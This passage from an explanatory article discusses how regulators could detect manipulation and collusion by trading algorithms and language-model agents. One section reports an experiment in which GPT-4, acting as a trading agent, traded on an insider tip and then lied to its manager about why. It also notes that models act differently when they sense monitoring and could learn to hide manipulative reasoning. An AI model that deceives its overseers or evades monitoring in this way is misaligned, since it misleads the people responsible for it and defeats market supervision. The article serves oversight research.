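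Exchanges also usually can't tell whether an ordinary customer typed an order or the customer's chatbot placed it. Robinhood already keeps outside agents in separate accounts, so it could easily mark their orders. If the mark also included the name of the underlying model, regulators could see whether thousands of agents running on the same model were selling in response to one false report. Orders would go unmarked when customers gave a chatbot their password, though brokers such as Charles Schwab already try to block that kind of access.

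### Posts and positions

Order records alone can't reveal a pump-and-dump, because the evidence is the link between the trades and the social media posts promoting the stock. The broker knows who owns the shares and the social media company knows which account wrote the post, but their records share no common identifier. Regulators can demand both sets of records, but only once they have a reason to suspect someone.

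The simplest approach would be to start from unusual price movements. When a small company's share price jumps and falls back, an investigator could list the posts made just before the jump and the accounts that bought before it and sold during it. The investigator would only then check whether the same people controlled the posts and the trading accounts. This would involve far fewer innocent people than a system that compared everyone's posts with their investments.

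The timing of an agent's posts and sales could strengthen the case. Suppose an agent sells a certain share in one trading hour out of ten. It posts praise for the share 20 times and sells within an hour after 15 of those posts. If the posts and sales were unrelated, a sale would be expected to follow only about two of the posts. The pattern could still be innocent, since good news might lead an agent both to praise a company and to sell after the price rises. The investigator would need to check whether the agent sells as often after similar news when it doesn't post.

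The connection is easiest to make with cryptocurrencies whose transactions are public, as with Truth Terminal's wallet. But those records don't show whether a person or a program initiated a transaction, and an agent's owner can use a wallet that nobody knows about.

Brokers could ask customers who use language-model agents to register any social media accounts the agent can use. Honest customers would probably comply, and the broker could then warn them if the agent praised a share they owned without disclosing that they owned it. A fraudster would leave an account off the list, so registration would be less useful against deliberate fraud than against accidental manipulation, which is the kind current rules handle worst.

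### Testing for collusion

Tacit collusion leaves little trace in posts or order records. High profits are weak evidence of it, since a firm may earn them through better forecasts or faster computers. A better method is to disturb the programs and see how they respond, as Dou and colleagues did when they forced one program to trade more aggressively for one period.

A regulator could repeat this test on copies of real programs in a simulated market. The tester would let them settle into their usual behaviour, make one of them place larger orders for a moment, and then follow everyone's orders and profits. The main results would point to different explanations:

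| Response of the other programs | Profit of the program that traded more | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They trade aggressively for a while, then return to caution | Rises, then falls below its usual level | The programs punish competition |
| They don't react | Rises | The programs have all learned to be too cautious |
| They don't react | Falls | The programs were already competing |

The tester would have to repeat the experiment many times, because random trades by others can hide a reaction or look like one. The tester should also keep the asset's true value the same. In a real market, traders have a good reason to respond to a rival's large order, since the rival may know something. A simulator can rule out that explanation.

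Even after seeing a clear reaction, the tester would not know why it happens. To find out, the tester could retrain the programs without any memory of the last price. In Dou and colleagues' quiet market, this removed the extra profit, which suggests that the programs had used the price to detect cheating. If the profit remained, a learning error would be the more likely cause.

No regulator is known to run such tests on firms' actual programs. Firms guard their programs closely, and a regulator would need programs from several rival firms at once, because collusion depends on how the programs interact. The tests might be run in the simulated markets that central banks are building for stress tests, but the designers of those markets plan to use their own agents.

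Real events can sometimes serve as a substitute. If one large market maker's computers fail for a day, or a new competitor arrives, economists can measure how the others change their prices. A similar event occurred on Nasdaq in May 1994, when newspapers reported research suggesting that market makers avoided certain prices. Market makers in several large shares quickly started to use those prices, and the gap between what buyers paid and sellers received shrank by nearly half. That response was hard to reconcile with the idea that competition had set the old prices. The change was easier to notice because it was sudden and everyone could see the quotes. A slow drift towards caution among learning programs would be much harder to detect.

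### Records inside the firm

Investigators could learn most about a program from its owner's records. The most useful would be:

- the reward, including every change to it
- the actions and tools available to the program
- the prompts and other instructions, for a language-model agent
- the version of the model that made each decision, and the data it read
- the results of tests in a sandbox, a closed environment in which the program can't affect the real market

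An investigator could use these records to find causes that the orders alone don't show. In Cartea and colleagues' model, for example, a program's penalty for holding shares helped determine whether it spoofed. If a firm reduced that penalty in April and the program started cancelling large bids in May, the investigator would have a likely explanation. Emails and test reports might then show whether anyone at the firm had noticed.

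The records would also let an investigator train one copy of the program in a simulated market where some traders read the order book and another copy in a market where nobody does. If only the first copy learned to place and cancel large bids, the bids would probably be profitable because they misled those traders. This would be stronger evidence of manipulation than a high cancellation rate, which honest market makers also have. But its strength would depend on how well the simulator represented real traders, which the firm's experts would surely dispute.

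Existing rules cover part of this. European firms must record material changes to their trading software, including who approved them. But the rules predate language-model agents and don't explicitly require firms to keep prompts or everything a model read. A firm that rents a model from an AI company may also be unable to reproduce a decision later, because the company can update or withdraw the model. The firm could at least save the model's inputs, outputs and version name when the decision is made.

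Retail agents are harder to investigate because the records are split among several parties. The broker has the orders, the AI company has the conversation, and the customer may have kept nothing. A broker that offers its own agent, as Robinhood now does, can much more easily keep instructions and orders together.

### Can an agent explain itself?

Unlike a Q-learning program, a language-model agent can answer questions about its trades, and it often writes out its reasoning before it acts. This might make it easier to supervise, but it is hard to judge how far to believe its answers and reasoning.

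In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, OpenAI's GPT-4 played a trading agent at an invented company that badly needed profits. Its manager had made clear that the company disapproved of insider trading. When a colleague told it about an unannounced merger, the model bought the shares anyway in most runs. It then hid the tip from its manager and gave another reason for the trade, though nobody had told it to break the rule or lie.

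Insider trading exploits secret information rather than giving other traders a false picture. The model is also long out of date, and the researchers had designed the situation to put it under pressure. But the experiment is still relevant to surveillance, because the model often acknowledged in a separate space for reasoning that the information came from an insider. An investigator who read that reasoning would have found the truth, even though the model's report to the manager was false.

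Investigators can't always rely on a model's written reasoning. A model may trade without writing out its reasons, and it may write more carefully if it expects someone to check. In the experiments Brunnermeier cites, models behaved differently when they detected signs of monitoring.

A plan to mislead other traders in an agent's reasoning log is strong evidence of manipulation, but the absence of such a plan does little to show that the agent is behaving honestly. Firms could make the logs less reliable by punishing an agent during training whenever its reasoning mentions manipulation, because the agent might learn to manipulate without mentioning it.

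Testing an agent's explanation is safer than trusting it. Suppose an agent says it cancelled its bids because of bad news about a company. The firm could give a copy of the agent the same situation without the news. If the copy cancels the bids just as often, the explanation is probably wrong. The agent may not have lied, since a model can be mistaken about the causes of its own decisions, but the firm would know not to rely on the explanation. Such tests require records that retail customers rarely keep.

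### One real case in a hundred alerts

More data does not help much if investigators can't deal with the alerts it produces. Suppose a market generates 1,000,000 sequences of orders, 100 of which are manipulative. A detector is right 99 per cent of the time on both kinds:

| | Detector raises an alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 manipulative sequences | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 innocent sequences | 9,999 | 989,901 |

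The detector misses only one manipulative sequence, but fewer than 1 per cent of its alerts are correct. If each alert takes half an hour to check, one person working full time would need almost three years to check them all. A busy market can generate a million sequences in much less than a day.

The problem arises because manipulation is rare, which is easy to miss in experiments. Spoofing made up 3.2 per cent of the sequences in the data that Byrd used to build a recogniser. At that rate, about 77 per cent of the alerts from the detector in the example would be correct. If only one sequence in 10,000 were manipulative, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent sequence in 10,000 if even half of its alerts were to be correct.

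A second test can help. If it is also right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, about 98 manipulative sequences and 100 innocent ones would fail both. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, a market maker that cancels many orders because prices are changing quickly may look suspicious on any test that counts cancellations. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as whether the account made money on the other side of the market.

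Account identifiers also make it possible to check whether the same account is flagged repeatedly. If an innocent account produces 100 sequences, the detector should flag about one of them. An account that spoofs in ten of its 100 sequences should receive about 11 alerts. If false alarms were independent, an innocent account would have less than one chance in ten million of receiving ten or more. But an honest program with an unusual strategy may trigger the same false alarm every time, so even a large number of alerts justifies an investigation but doesn't prove manipulation.

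False alarms take up investigators' time and can also discourage legitimate trading. If suspicion alone led to a trading ban, market makers might quote fewer prices or cancel orders too slowly, and everyone else would pay more to trade. But if the threshold for an alert is too high, the detector will miss new strategies, which are the ones a learning agent is most likely to produce. A sensible system would use alerts to decide which cases to investigate first, and penalize only those that a human investigation confirms. Manipulators can also adapt to detectors, so no fixed set of tests will work indefinitely.

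### New tools, costs and privacy

Regulators are starting to use AI for this work. Michael Selig, the chairman of the American futures regulator, has said that his agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies are using AI to monitor traders' exposures and communications. Britain's FCA hopes to use AI agents in a similar way, while ESMA has so far worked mainly on the rules for firms.

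Language models could be particularly useful for sorting alerts. A model could collect the news, related accounts and earlier alerts for each one, then put the most suspicious cases at the top. It could also compare posts with trades faster than a person could. But a model that reads posts can be fooled by them, as the trading agents in Wang and Saxena's experiments were. Regulators should publish how many alerts their tools produce and how many lead to a case. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a tool is useful or produces mostly false alarms.

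Data collection is expensive and intrusive. The Consolidated Audit Trail costs American markets well over $100 million a year. Critics objected that it put personal information about millions of investors in one place, where hackers might steal it. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth to the database. Regulators can still follow one person's trades through a coded identifier, and they can ask the broker for a name when they have a reason. Coded identifiers could work the same way for agents.

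The four kinds of evidence differ greatly in cost. Marking orders that come from agents, and recording when a firm retrained a program, would add a little information to reports that firms already send. Saving rewards, prompts and model versions would also be cheap, because software can do it automatically. Firms could keep these records themselves and hand them over only during an investigation, which would protect their trade secrets better than sending everything to a regulator.

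Tests for collusion would be much more expensive. A regulator would have to build a realistic simulator, hire people who understood it, and protect some of the most valuable software in finance. The expense is hard to justify for every market, but might be worthwhile where a few firms supply most of the liquidity and their programs learn from market data.

Linking people's posts to their trading positions raises the hardest privacy questions. A permanent database of what people say and own would tempt hackers and governments that wanted it for other purposes, and most people in it would never have manipulated a market. Searching posts and positions only after a suspicious price movement would miss some small schemes, but it would leave most people's records unexamined. Records of conversations with retail agents need similar care, because a customer who asks an agent to invest may also tell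 it about debts, an illness or a divorce. A broker could keep the agent's orders, posts and trading instructions for several years and delete the rest of the conversation much sooner.
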